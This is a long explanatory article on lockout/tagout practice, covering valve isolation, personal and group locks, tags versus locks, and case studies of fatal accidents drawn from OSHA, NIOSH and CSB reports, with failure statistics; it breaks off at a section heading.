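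HSG253 does not set an acceptable leakage rate. In *HSE webinar follow-up* (2026), a set of answers published by the trade magazine HSM, HSE left companies to set their own, based on the fluid and what a release could do. HSE also said that workers must test every valve that an isolation relies on. An extra valve that they can't test may still be worth closing, but it doesn't count as proven. If a required valve has no test point, the 2004 draft advises crews to isolate a larger section of the plant or postpone the job until a shutdown.

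Positive isolation is more trustworthy, but fitting a spade means opening the pipe while only valves protect the fitters. One webinar attendee called this a Catch-22, because high-pressure gas nearly always requires positive isolation, and the same standard would then apply to installing it. HSE agreed that planners should weigh the time and risk of fitting the spade against those of the job itself. For work lasting less than about a day, a proved double block and bleed may be enough, though perhaps not for very toxic substances. This seems sensible for a ten-minute filter change, but it makes safety depend more on the valve tests.

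Valves may also be far from the people who depend on them. In OSHA's training case *Sour Water Pipeline Repairs*, the crew broke the rule by starting work without verifying that two valves at a tank farm were isolated. HSE expects someone from the site to show visiting technicians that there is no pressure or leakage before they open anything.

A test that finds no pressure can stop being valid within minutes. The UKOPA draft describes a job in which workers removed a blank from a pipe behind a single closed valve and found no pressure. While inspecting the joint, an operator accidentally caught the valve's handle and opened it, and the contents escaped. Ball valves are particularly vulnerable because a quarter turn opens them fully. The draft calls for workers to lock such valves or remove their handles, and to prove an isolation again if it stays in place for more than one shift or they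 leave it unattended.

The test itself can leave a hazard behind. Webb describes a gas release from a bleed valve that workers had used to prove an isolation before removing a pressure safety valve. The bleed valve was still open when the plant returned to service, and the blank flange over it was loose. The job's paperwork did not mention either part, so workers had no written reminder to close the valve or tighten the flange.

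## Who holds the locks and who may restart the machine

A test shows that a machine is safe at that moment, but whether it stays safe for the rest of the job depends on who can turn it back on. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Lockout!*, a leaflet for sawmills, describes a worker who switched off a machine to put its chains back on a sprocket but did not lock the power. A colleague noticed that the machine wasn't running and switched it back on, seriously injuring the worker.

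The usual remedy is "one person, one lock, one key." Everyone who works on the machine hangs a personal lock marked with their name or number, and keeps the key until they finish. The machine then can't run until each person who could be hurt has removed their own lock, even if a supervisor is certain that everyone has left.

As the crew grows, the supervisor is more likely to be wrong in believing that everyone is out of the machine. Suppose that when a job seems finished, each of 15 workers has a 1 percent chance of still being inside without the supervisor knowing. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person is inside is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 percent.

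OSHA's 1988 proposal would have let one lock, applied by the person in charge, protect a whole crew. After the hearings, OSHA decided that each member also needed a personal lock or tag, so that nobody had to depend entirely on other people. Anyone who sees the lock or tag can also tell that its owner is still working.

The system protects only people who use it. If someone steps in "for a second" without hanging a lock, the rest of the crew can't tell from the locks that they are there. A spare key in an office drawer lets someone else remove a worker's lock.

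### A group lockout with 15 workers

Suppose 15 people are overhauling a production line with six isolation points. If each of them locked every point, they would need 90 locks, and everyone would have to visit all six points at the start and end of the job. With a lockbox, they need 21:

1. A lead worker shuts down the line, operates the six energy isolating devices and puts one lock on each. The lead worker then deals with the stored energy and tests the line.
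2. The six keys go into a box that closes with padlocks.
3. Each of the 15 workers hangs a personal lock on the box and keeps the key.
4. The workers verify the isolation and start the job.
5. Each worker removes their own lock on finishing. When 14 locks are off, the box is still shut. Only after the last one comes off can anyone reach the six keys.

The lockbox reduces the number of locks by 69, but it makes everyone depend on the lead worker's list. If the lead worker missed a seventh isolation point on the line, all 15 workers are exposed to it, so each worker normally verifies the isolation too. On complex jobs with many people and devices, OSHA lets the lead worker verify it for the group, but the others must know they have the right to check it themselves. A worker who checks hangs a personal lock first, so that nobody can restore the power after the test.

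If the 15 workers belong to three crews of five, each crew can have its own smaller box. Each crew leader locks the main box and puts the key in the crew's box, which the crew members then lock. This takes 24 locks. A leader can't unlock the main box until all five members of the crew have finished, and each leader has to keep track of only five people.

Some jobs are too large for every worker to lock every isolation point. The chemical industry told OSHA in the 1980s that an overhaul could involve 100 or more isolation points and at least 25 workers, which would mean 2,500 locks if everyone locked everything. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, said that applying the locks or tags alone could take a day or more.

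For such jobs, OSHA accepts a system of signatures. The isolation points stay locked or tagged, and workers sign a work permit when they arrive and again when they leave. Before the machine goes back into service, the lead worker and the operations supervisor compare the permits with the list of people on the job. This is more practical than thousands of locks, but a missing signature doesn't physically prevent a restart, so someone has to notice it.

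Keeping track of people by word of mouth is not enough. In a 2005 case involving Exelon's LaSalle nuclear plant, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission upheld a citation on this point, holding that the rule clearly requires a personal lock or tag for each worker, even in a group that uses tags.

### Shift changes

At the end of a shift, departing workers want to take their locks home, but the next crew may not have arrived. If all 15 locks come off the box at three o'clock, anyone could take the keys inside and restart a half-assembled line.

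The simplest way to keep a machine locked out during a shift change is to overlap the shifts, so that the new workers hang their locks before the departing workers remove theirs. If the shifts don't overlap, a departing worker can attach a temporary lock or tag, which the replacement removes only after adding a personal lock. OSHA also lets workers leave their locks on until the whole job is done, although a restart might then have to wait for an off-duty worker to return.

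Long jobs often use a "job lock," which is the first lock put on the lockbox and the last one removed. The lead worker on each shift has a key to it. Because one person may apply this lock and another remove it, it keeps the machine isolated between shifts but does not replace anyone's personal lock.

The new crew also has to verify the isolation. OSHA does not let arriving workers rely on the assurance of a supervisor who has left. On complex jobs, the lead worker on the new shift can do the check for the group, as a lead worker can at the start of the job.

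### Contractors

An outside contractor may know the machine well but not the plant's locks, tags or warning signals, and the plant's staff may not recognize the contractor's tags. So each group could follow its own procedure correctly and still endanger the other.

The OSHA rule requires the plant and the contractor to tell each other about their lockout or tagout procedures, and they often exchange them in writing. The plant must also make sure that its staff understand and obey the contractor's restrictions. Some plants don't let contractors shut down equipment. There, plant staff isolate the machine, and the contractor's workers hang their personal locks on the plant's lockbox and verify the isolation.

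Several companies wanted OSHA to require contractors to use the plant's procedure. OSHA refused, reasoning that workers might be less safe with an unfamiliar procedure than with their own. WorkSafe New Zealand instead tells sawmills to make sure contractors meet the company's lockout requirements before starting. A single procedure is easier for a mixed crew to follow, but only if the contractor's workers have time to learn it.

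### Powering the machine for a test

Some repairs can't be finished with the power off. A mechanic who has replaced a conveyor belt, for instance, may need to run it to see whether it drifts to one side. The OSHA rule allows a temporary restart in this order:

1. Clear away tools and materials.
2. Move everyone out of the danger area.
3. Remove the locks or tags.
4. Turn on the power and do the test.
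5. Shut the machine down, isolate it, lock it and verify it again before anyone goes back to work.

In the 15-person example, everyone has to take their lock off the box, even if only one mechanic needs the test. If the test requires only the conveyor's power supply, the lead worker can take out the key to that isolation point and leave the other five locked. WorkSafe New Zealand likewise says only the parts essential to the work may have power. If someone has to stay close to the moving belt, OSHA requires other protection, such as guards.

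Repeated tests are tedious, because four in one shift would require the crew to remove 60 personal locks and put 60 back. The exception covers only the time the machine actually needs power, so it doesn't allow the crew to leave the locks off between tests, though they might be tempted to.

### Returning the machine to service

When the repair is finished, the workers remove tools and spare parts and check that the machine is intact, with its guards in place. They do this while the locks are still on, because someone refitting a guard may have their hands inside the machine. They then check that everyone is clear. On a small machine a look around may be enough, but a large one may need a horn or bell.

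Next, each worker removes their own lock. The employer or an authorized employee tells the operators and anyone else affected that the locks are off, and only then can someone start the machine. WorkSafe New Zealand recommends checking the area again just before restoring power. This is sensible because, with the locks off, the machine could start while someone is retrieving a forgotten wrench.

After the last worker removes their lock from the lockbox, the lead worker must still confirm that the job is complete before taking out the six keys and unlocking the isolation points. Control then normally returns to the operators, who start the machine using its usual procedure.

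### Removing an absent worker's lock

Sooner or later, a worker goes home with the key to a lock that is still on the box. The supervisor finds the repair finished, the production line idle and one lock left, but can't tell from the lock whether its owner forgot it or is still inside the machine. Cutting it off on the assumption that it was forgotten could therefore endanger someone.

The OSHA rule lets an employer have the lock removed only under a written procedure that is already part of its energy control program, and for which it has provided training. The employer must be able to show that the procedure is as safe as having the owner remove the lock. At a minimum, the employer must:

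- verify that the worker is not at the facility;
- make all reasonable efforts to contact the worker and explain that the lock is off;
- make sure the worker knows this before starting work there again.

To meet the first condition, the supervisor has to look for the worker throughout the plant, not just inside the machine. If the worker is in the cafeteria or at the other end of the plant, the supervisor has to ask them to remove the lock. The last condition protects a worker who returns the next morning and reaches into the machine, thinking it is still locked.

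Unions and companies disagreed about this exception. Several commenters told OSHA that any exception would be unsafe, while others wanted more freedom for employers. In 1989 the agency wrote of "a true emergency" and said it could imagine very few cases that would justify removing someone else's lock. The rule itself is looser. It requires only that the worker be unavailable and that the employer meet the conditions, though convenience is still not an acceptable reason.

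### Why tags rank below locks

A tag cannot hold a switch or valve in position. It can also blow off, get wet or become unreadable, and some workers may not understand the language on it. OSHA requires the tag's fastener to withstand a pull of at least 50 pounds, about as much as a strong nylon cable tie. That strength prevents accidental removal, but anyone with a pocketknife can cut the fastener.

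Tags may also create a false sense of security, because workers may act as though a tag makes a restart impossible. OSHA cites the death of a 53-year-old electrician at a West Virginia power plant. The electrician was one of three contract workers cleaning the compartments of a switch house before an inspection. A circuit breaker protecting the equipment was open and tagged but not locked, which was consistent with the plant's procedures. Plant staff restored the power without the crew's knowledge, and the electrician touched two terminals at 6,900 volts.

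At the 1988 hearings, one company made a good case for tags. Its employees had worked more than 488 million hours since January 1980 with 130 lost-time accidents, only one of which was even marginally related to tagout. The company argued that procedures, training and accountability mattered more than the choice of device, and it disciplined anyone who violated a tag.

That record doesn't show that tags are as good as locks. It works out to one lost-time accident of any kind for every 1,900 years of full-time work, so the company was evidently very good at safety in general, and there was no similar company using locks to compare it with. Some opponents claimed that tags alone led to more accidents than no safeguard at all, but other participants pointed out that there were no data on accidents involving tagged machines.

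OSHA concluded that tagout can work with detailed procedures, thorough training, regular reinforcement and discipline. It considered discipline the most critical of these and the hardest to write into a regulation. A lock depends less on discipline because it still works when a coworker is careless or badly trained. OSHA issued *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993) after a federal appeals court, in *UAW v. OSHA*, sent the rule back for further consideration of three issues, including how the agency sets safety standards. The rule still includes the preference for locks.

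A tag alone is enough only on a device that can't take a lock. OSHA estimated in 1989 that about 10 percent of electrical disconnects and a third of valves couldn't be locked. A device can count as lockable without a built-in hole for a padlock. For example, an employer must treat a valve as lockable if a worker can secure it with a chain and padlock without permanently altering it.

OSHA requires an employer that uses a tag instead of a lock on a lockable device to add at least one other safety measure, an arrangement it calls "Tags Plus." Workers might remove a fuse, take the handle off a valve, or open a second disconnect switch. Then someone who ignores or doesn't see the tag can't restore the energy by moving just one switch or valve.

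The additional measure has to control the same energy as the tagged device. Blocking a machine's start switch may keep its motor from running if someone closes a tagged electrical disconnect, but it may not stop hydraulic oil or compressed air from moving the machine. The rule does not require an additional measure for devices that can't take a lock, even though the tag may be the only safeguard against a restart. Removing a fuse or closing a second valve would be a sensible precaution there too.

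## Accidents in which an energy source was missed

A lock protects workers only from the energy source it controls. In the accidents below, workers had isolated only part of a machine, or none of it, and a part that was not isolated moved, leaked or started. Investigators usually recorded which switches and valves were open, so readers can consider which of OSHA's six steps could have prevented the harm. Two of the accidents did not involve a missed source, because the worker had not started a lockout.

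### Two deaths inside debarkers

A debarker strips the bark from logs at a sawmill. Heavy toothed rolls above and below grip each log as it passes through.

On January 17, 2006, a 52-year-old millwright at a South Carolina lumber mill stayed after his shift to weld new metal onto the worn teeth of a debarker's feed rolls. He had never done this job before. According to NIOSH's *Millwright Killed When Pinned Between the Feed Rolls of a Debarker* (2007), the machine had seven energy sources to lock out, six electrical and one pneumatic. The millwright put his own locks on two electrical disconnects. He left the other four on, along with the compressed air that moved the rolls up and down.

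About ten minutes into the job, he put his head between the upper and lower rolls to reach more of the teeth. The air system cycled automatically and the rolls closed on him. He was working alone, and his supervisor found him 20 to 30 minutes after last seeing him.

The mill's written procedure for this machine listed the air valve and gave its location as the "right-bottom side of the debarker." A worker at the front of the machine could not see the valve and, to reach it, had to climb to a metal catwalk, walk 20 feet and go down steep steps at the back. The procedure included switching off the electrical breakers in a room under the saw booth but did not mention locking them. It had no steps for bleeding the air, blocking the rolls or checking that the pressure was gone.

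The list therefore included the air supply, but not in a form that someone new to the job could easily use. Another possible explanation is that the millwright had too few locks, since NIOSH could not establish how many he was carrying. The investigator also had to rely mainly on official records, because the mill's safety manager did not return phone calls.

The best chance to prevent this death was during step 1, preparation. A drawing of the machine with all seven isolation points marked would have shown the millwright that five were still open. NIOSH recommended posting such a drawing and having the worker and supervisor sign a checklist before the repair. Opening a vent on the line would have revealed the air pressure, whereas a start attempt might not have.

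NIOSH also suggested asking the manufacturer to redesign the machine so that it needed only one electrical lock and one air lock. Using the same calculation as for the case packer's seven sources, a worker with a 95 percent chance of locking each point would lock all of them 90 percent of the time instead of 70 percent.

Closing the air valve alone would not have made the debarker safe. After the supervisor shut off the air, coworkers still needed a chain jack to lift the upper roll off the millwright.

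Two years earlier, on a Saturday in February 2004, a press roll weighing about 6,000 pounds crushed and killed a 24-year-old millwright at an Oregon sawmill. OR-FACE, the state's program for investigating workplace deaths, describes the accident in *Sawmill worker crushed during debarker maintenance*. The millwright was kneeling on the lower roll of a debarker to grind its teeth. He had switched off the electricity at a panel within five feet of the machine, but compressed air was holding up the press roll above him.

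In another part of the mill, a coworker who had been there for six weeks was replacing an oil injector on the compressed-air system. The coworker shut off the compressor and released the pressure, which is normally correct before opening an air line. Without air, the press roll sinks under its own weight in about 15 seconds. It came down on the millwright and crushed him.

The millwright didn't know about the work on the air system, and the coworker didn't know that anyone was under the roll or that the roll would fall. Two steel pins for holding up the roll hung on chains from the debarker's frame. The plant manager said the millwright had shown that he knew how to use them, but the mill had no training records to confirm this.

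Nobody had locked or tagged the electrical panels, so the accident involved both a missing lockout and a failure to control stored energy. Electricity wasn't holding up the roll, so the millwright would have been saved by step 5, in which workers release or restrain stored energy, and not by locking the panels. OR-FACE concluded that the pins would have stopped the roll.

OR-FACE also proposed that workers lock or tag the compressed-air controls so that a coworker could not turn the air off unexpectedly. This would also have prevented the accident, but it is a poor substitute for a pin because a locked-on air supply can still fail if a hose bursts.

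### Blades that keep turning

In three accidents at sawmills in British Columbia, workers suffered serious cuts or amputations from machines they thought were locked out. The blades or cutting heads were still coasting to a stop when the workers reached in or otherwise touched them. OHS Insider's *Sawmill Incidents Prompt Lockout Hazard Alert from WorkSafeBC* summarizes the warning that the province's workplace safety agency issued afterwards.

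Workers can easily miss the energy in a coasting blade because it is present for only a few minutes after each shutdown. A surveyor who lists the machine's energy sources after the blade has stopped will miss this one. WorkSafeBC also warned that workers may not be able to tell by sight, sound or touch whether a part has completely stopped.

The remedy is again step 5, which here means waiting for the moving parts to stop or braking them. WorkSafeBC advised workers to apply any brake after shutting off and locking out the machine. This order works for a mechanical brake but not for an electrical brake that needs the power the lockout has cut off.

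The agency also suggested sensors that flash a light while a part is moving. As with voltage indicator lights, the light being off would not prove that the blade had stopped.

### A hydraulic repair beside lit burners

On September 3, 1991, a fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people and injured more than 50. It began with a repair to a conveyor that fed chicken into a large cooking vat.

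The U.S. Fire Administration's *Chicken Processing Plant Fires* describes how a maintenance worker repaired a leak in the hydraulic line that drove the conveyor. The worker turned the line off, drained it and fitted a factory-made replacement. The new line was long enough to drag on the floor, where people might trip over it, so the worker got permission to cut it shorter and put one of the plant's own connectors on the end.

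The line was rated for 3,000 psi, and the system normally ran at about 800 psi, with peaks of up to 1,500. But soon after the pressure came back, the line separated at the connector. Hydraulic fluid sprayed onto the concrete floor and splashed into the gas flames that heated the vat. The fluid vaporized and ignited, and the broken line fed about 50 more gallons into the fire before the electricity failed and the pump stopped. Thick smoke filled much of the plant in less than two minutes.

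The worker had isolated and drained the hydraulic line, and the repair itself hurt nobody, but nobody had shut off the gas to the cooker's burners. Because the burners were part of the cooker, a lockout that covered only the conveyor's own supplies would have left them lit. A check of the surroundings, like the one at the end of SLAC's survey, could have identified the burners as a hazard, since a hydraulic line under pressure ran close to an open flame.

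The remaining opportunity to limit the consequences came when the worker restored the pressure. This was effectively the first test of a modified part, done with the burners on and a full shift at work. Clearing the area and testing the line with the gas off would have limited the failure to an oil spill.

Tyson Foods had a very similar fire three months earlier at a plant in North Little Rock, Arkansas. Vibration had stripped the threads of a nut in the cooker's hydraulic system, and fluid at about 800 psi sprayed into the burners. Tyson told the U.S. Fire Administration that its lockout procedures required workers to test every repaired system before returning it to use. The company said that if workers had found the bad nut in time, they would have replaced it and pressurized the line before turning the gas back on. That is the right order, but the procedure did not prevent the fire because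 nobody knew the nut needed repair.

All 115 people at the Tyson plant escaped unhurt within three minutes. Fire-resistant walls surrounded the cookers, and the company held regular drills. At the Hamlet plant, several exits were locked or blocked. According to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Hamlet Fire Among State’s Worst Disasters* (2016), the plant had no sprinklers or fire alarm and had never had a safety inspection. Although the lit burners started the fire, the locked doors and missing precautions explain much of the death toll.

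### A leaking valve at the Torrance refinery

The explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, on February 18, 2015, killed nobody, but it is one of the most instructive cases because work continued after workers saw clear evidence that their isolation had failed. The details come from *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

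The explosion occurred in a unit that uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline. The catalyst circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapor and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off the catalyst. If the vapor gets into the air side without burning there, it can explode downstream.

While the unit idled, two safeguards kept the vapor out of the air side. One was a pair of closed slide valves, each covered by a layer of catalyst that was supposed to plug the gap. The other was steam, which operators fed into the reactor to keep its pressure above that of the main column, a distillation tower that still contained hydrocarbons.

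On February 16, heavy vibration in the expander, a turbine on the air side, caused the control system to put the unit into this idling state. One of the slide valves had eroded during six years of operation and could not seal. The catalyst on top of it drained away within minutes, leaving only the steam.

Managers wanted to open the expander to inspect it but could not isolate it as the refinery's safety rules required, so they reused a "variance," a written exception to those rules, from a similar job in 2012. They planned to bolt a blind into the expander's outlet while relying on the slide valves and a steam flow of at least 2,000 pounds an hour.

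On the morning of February 18, workers arrived to fit the blind and found steam pouring from the open flange. The steam had come from the reactor through the valve that was supposed to be closed. A manager overseeing the job wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The leak should have invalidated it, but the work went ahead.

A shift supervisor then ordered a cut in the steam, the only barrier still working, so that workers could get close to the flange. Over the morning, the total flow into the reactor fell from about 45,000 to 18,000 pounds an hour. That was still nine times the minimum in the variance, but a leak in a heat exchanger had raised the pressure in the main column, and the steam could no longer hold the hydrocarbons back. They flowed through the reactor and the leaking valve into the air side.

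At 8:07 a.m., a maintenance supervisor's personal gas monitor went off, a sign that hydrocarbons were escaping. People kept working near the expander. At about 8:40, several more monitors sounded and operators began to evacuate the unit. They also increased the steam, but too late. At 8:48 the vapor exploded in the electrostatic precipitator, which was still on. The precipitator uses electrically charged plates to remove dust from the exhaust gas, and these plates produce sparks in normal operation.

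Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries they suffered while running away. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which can be lethal in very small concentrations.

Two energy sources were uncontrolled here. The hydrocarbons were behind a valve that did not isolate them, and the precipitator had power even though it was downstream of the job. Step 6, verification, detected the first problem. The steam at the flange was as clear as a pressure gauge reading, but managers treated it as an obstacle to the work. A rule requiring them to end the job and shut down the whole unit if there was any flow at the flange would have left less room for that decision.

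CSB found that refinery management had permitted the crew to open the equipment without meeting the refinery's own standards. Hourly workers, who may have known that the unit usually idled on much more steam, had no part in evaluating the limit. AIHA (2017), an association of occupational health specialists, correctly reported that workers had violated the company's lockout/tagout requirements before the explosion, but this could give the wrong impression about who was responsible.

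The second source was easier to deal with. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concluded in its summary of the accident that refineries should cut the power to a precipitator if an explosive mixture could enter it. According to CSB, the refinery's next owner changed the controls so that the precipitator automatically loses power whenever the main air blower stops. In 2015 the blower stopped on February 16, so the same change would probably have removed the sparks two days before the explosion.

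### The wrong pipe at Deer Park

At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, workers had correctly isolated a pipe, but a crew opened a different one. CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) describes two identical, adjacent processing lines that shared access platforms. In October 2024, one was shut down for maintenance while the other kept running. CSB noted in an update soon after the accident that operators had depressurized the shut-down line and flushed it with nitrogen.

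On October 10, two workers from the contractor Repcon went to open a flange on the empty line, but at 4:23 p.m. they loosened the matching flange on the live line, five feet away. About 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, escaped over nearly an hour. It killed one of the Repcon workers and drifted into the neighboring unit, where it killed another contractor's employee, who did not know about the leak.

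The crew had several chances to identify the right flange, and each of them failed:

- The refinery gave the crew a drawing and a list of flanges, but nobody could have found the right one from these alone.
- Operators had hung an identification tag for the flange on a platform railing above it, where the workers did not see it.
- The work permit included an instruction to stop and get an operator before opening any pipe that carried hydrogen sulfide. The permit covered several different jobs, and the workers overlooked the instruction.

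Without a clear marker, the workers looked for a flange whose locking device was unlocked. Elsewhere in the refinery, they had often seen unlocked devices on flanges that were ready to open, so they took one as a sign that they had found the right place, although the refinery had never intended it to mean that.

The crew's previous assignment made the mistake more likely. The workers had come from a nearby unit that was completely shut down, with every pipe empty. The refinery moved them without explaining the hazards of the new area, and they did not realize they had entered a different unit or that part of it was running.

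A complete list of energy sources and a lock on every valve would not have prevented these deaths, because the isolation was on the other line. This refinery accident resembles the earlier example in which someone locks out one case packer and climbs into its twin. The crew would have caught the error at Step 6 only if they had checked the flange they were about to open. The permit's instruction to fetch an operator could have led to that check, but it depended on the crew noticing a line of text.

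CSB found that refineries and chemical plants regularly have releases because someone opens the wrong equipment, yet no industry standard covers how to mark the right equipment. It noted that marking standards have reduced such errors in health care and utilities. CSB asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines for marking equipment and for removing the marks when the job ends. At Deer Park, the line whose release killed the workers had gone through the same maintenance a week earlier, and a tag left over from that job could also have led a crew to the wrong pipe.

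### A pump that started by itself

The deaths at Aghorn Operating's pump station in Odessa, Texas, happened partly because equipment was not locked out. The station pumped water from oil wells back underground to push out more oil, and the water contained hydrogen sulfide.

On the evening of October 26, 2019, an automatic phone message alerted the employee on duty to a pump fault. CSB's *Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Aghorn Operating Waterflood Station* (2021) concludes that he drove to the station, entered the pump house and began closing valves to isolate the pump. He closed the discharge valve almost completely and the suction valve about halfway. The pump's main electrical disconnect was still on, and its control switch was set to "automatic."

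In that setting, a programmable controller started the pump whenever the water in a supply tank reached a certain level, which happened at some point that night. Water and gas escaped through a broken plunger, one of the rods that pressurize the water, and the gas killed the employee. His wife drove to the station hours later to look for him and died next to him. Their two children were in her car outside and survived.

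Aghorn had no written lockout procedure, but it did have one that employees passed on by word of mouth:

1. Turn the control switch to "off."
2. Open the main disconnect.
3. Put an orange flag on the disconnect.
4. Turn the control switch to "hand," which would normally start the pump.
5. Check that the pump doesn't start.
6. Turn the control switch back to "off."

The practice includes isolation and a reasonable start test, although a flag can't hold a disconnect open. The employee had followed it as recently as September, according to his notes. It is unknown why he did not follow it this time. He may have thought of closing the valves as a quick response to an alarm rather than as maintenance.

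The missing step was therefore step 3, which did not require anyone to discover a hidden source. It is less certain that this step would have saved him, because CSB could not determine whether the plunger broke when the pump restarted beside him or before he arrived. If the restart broke it, a locked disconnect would probably have prevented the leak. If it broke earlier, the gas was already in the building, and so was the control switch he needed to turn first.

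Cutting off the electricity would not have stopped an existing leak either. An Aghorn employee with breathing equipment switched off the pump and its disconnect late that night, but water was still coming out of it the next morning. The leak stopped only when firefighters closed a valve at the bottom of the supply tank. Fully isolating the pump therefore required shutting off the water as well as the power, but Aghorn's unwritten procedure, as one employee described it to CSB, covered only the power.

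A working gas alarm could have protected the employee in either case. The station's detectors were not communicating with the alarm panel, and he had left his personal detector in his truck, where emergency crews found it sounding.

### A jam at a paper mill

According to Washington State's account, a more recent death involved no hidden energy source. A 32-year-old operator died on March 8, 2024, in a machine that stacks cardboard boxes for shipping. Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Report Details Fatal Paper Mill Machine Accident* (2026) covers the findings, which the state's labor department published on November 2, 2026.

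The machine jammed soon after the start of the shift. The operator was alone in an isolated area and called supervisors four times in about 45 minutes. In the last call, he said that the machine's stacking arms had caught on some boxes and that he didn't know how to clear the jam. While waiting for help, he went through the gate around the machine and tried to clear it himself. About 35 minutes after that call, coworkers found him pinned between the arms and the conveyor.

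The operator had not shut off the machine's energy, although he had received lockout training for that machine. The investigators also found that the employer did not consistently enforce its procedures. A better survey would not have helped, since the operator skipped the whole lockout sequence. Even a proper lockout would have required care in step 5, because arms resting on jammed boxes may drop when someone pulls the boxes out.

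The employer permanently removed the manufacturer's guards in 2017, when it installed the gate. Between 2016 and 2021 it received three hazard assessments that found the guarding inadequate and recommended doors with interlocks that would stop the machine when opened. An interlocked door does not count as isolation, for the reasons given earlier, but an interlock would have tripped when the operator opened the gate, which is the only action the operator is known to have taken.

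In August 2026, OSHA announced repeat citations against a Wisconsin food manufacturer where two workers died and another went to the hospital. It cited the company for failing to develop, document and use lockout procedures for its kettles, and for failing to train workers in them. The citations do not establish that a lockout would have prevented the deaths.

### Sorting the failures

The accidents fall into seven groups according to what went wrong with the isolation. Some belong in more than one.

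| What went wrong | Main example | Also a factor in | Where a check could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source not properly on the list | South Carolina debarker | Aghorn (the water supply) | Step 1: a drawing with every isolation point |
| Stored energy | Oregon debarker; British Columbia sawmills | South Carolina debarker (the weight of the upper roll) | Step 5: pin the load or wait for the blade |
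| Energy from adjoining equipment | Hamlet | Torrance (the precipitator) | Step 1: a survey of the surroundings |
| Leaking isolation | Torrance | None | Step 6: stop the job if anything comes through |
| Automatic restart | Aghorn | South Carolina debarker (the rolls cycled by themselves) | Steps 3 and 4: open and lock the disconnect |
| Wrong equipment | Deer Park | None | Step 6: check the flange itself before opening it |
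| No lockout | Washington paper mill | Aghorn; Oregon debarker | Enforcement and supervision before step 1 |

How an accident is classified depends partly on which fix seems most direct. The South Carolina death could be classed as automatic restart, since the rolls moved without anyone touching a control. It is listed here because almost any production machine can move by itself if its air supply is on, and it is more useful to ask why the millwright left the air on. Aghorn is listed under both automatic restart and missing lockout because the controller started the pump, and it is still not known why the employee left the disconnect on.

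A more thorough survey of energy sources would have addressed the main failure in only two of the groups, those that include the South Carolina debarker and Hamlet accidents. In Oregon, the pins were hanging on the machine, and at Torrance people could see the steam.

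## How well lockout/tagout works in practice

In most of the accidents described above, somebody had isolated at least part of the equipment. But in larger collections of fatal cases, most of the victims were working on machines that nobody had tried to lock out.

### What causes the deaths

Nobody has an exact count of lockout deaths in the United States. The standard cause-of-death codes can record that a machine killed someone, but not that the machine was under repair and still had power. Researchers therefore rely on investigation files, and the results depend on whose files they use. The United Auto Workers attributed 83 of its members' 414 workplace deaths from 1973 to 1995 (20 percent) to inadequate energy control. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2015) reports a share of 9 percent of deaths and 16 percent of nonfatal catastrophic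 injuries in OSHA's investigation summaries for manufacturing from 2003 to 2013.

The most widely quoted breakdown of causes comes from NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types* (1999). Between 1982 and 1997 the agency investigated 1,281 fatal incidents in 20 states. Of these, 152 happened while people were installing, maintaining or repairing equipment, and NIOSH sorted them by what had gone wrong:

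- In 124 incidents (82 percent), workers did not completely de-energize, isolate or block the energy source, or release its energy.
- In 17 (11 percent), they de-energized the equipment but did not lock and tag it.
- In 11 (7 percent), they did not verify that it was de-energized.

NIOSH's 82 percent covers both people who overlooked one energy source and people who controlled none, so it doesn't measure how often sources are missed. Two deaths in its case reports fit the same wording. The owner of a repair business raised and blocked a heavy road roller before removing a wheel, but left the tire full of air, and the rim flew off and killed him. A landfill worker, who had not tried to make the equipment safe, died after he rode a running conveyor up to a jam in a trash compactor and fell in.

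The three counts add up to 152, so each incident is counted only once even if several things went wrong. In the 1995 death at the Tennessee concrete-pipe plant, for instance, the breaker had no lock and the victim also skipped the usual test. Anyone who never shut a machine down also failed to verify that it was off. Testing could therefore have prevented many more than 7 percent of these deaths.

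NIOSH's 2011 bulletin *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death* extends the count to 185 deaths through 2006. Incomplete de-energizing was a factor in 142 of them and a missing lock or tag in 31. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 33 newer deaths, of which 18 involved incomplete de-energizing and 14 a missing lock or tag. If NIOSH sorted both sets the same way, missing locks or tags made up a much larger share of the newer deaths, but 33 deaths are too few to establish a trend.

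In *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008) asked more directly whether anyone had attempted a lockout. They reviewed every fatal manufacturing incident from 1984 to 1997 listed under the keyword "lockout" in OSHA's database, and coded the written summaries without knowing the dates. The 592 incidents killed 624 people.

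| What the summary indicated | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely no lockout attempt | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably no lockout attempt | 55 | 9.3% |
| Lockout attempt failed through human error | 31 | 5.2% |
| Mechanical failure despite energy control procedures | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

A second reader coded a tenth of the summaries and agreed with the first on this question 80 percent of the time. The kappa score, which allows for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two readers always agree, was 0.59. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern but not differences of a few percentage points. (The 2011 NIOSH bulletin misreports this study. It gives 348 as the total number of cases and says that more than half of those involved no attempt.)

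Of the 347 victims whose occupation OSHA's summaries gave, 107 were maintenance and repair workers and 104 were operators or production workers. The most common combination of task and machine was cleaning a mixer, with 26 incidents, followed by cleaning a conveyor, with 23. Many operators count as affected employees, whose training covers only the purpose and use of lockout. Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggest that employers train some of them as authorized employees, which makes sense for anyone who regularly reaches into a machine to clean or unjam it.

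### How many deaths involve a missed source

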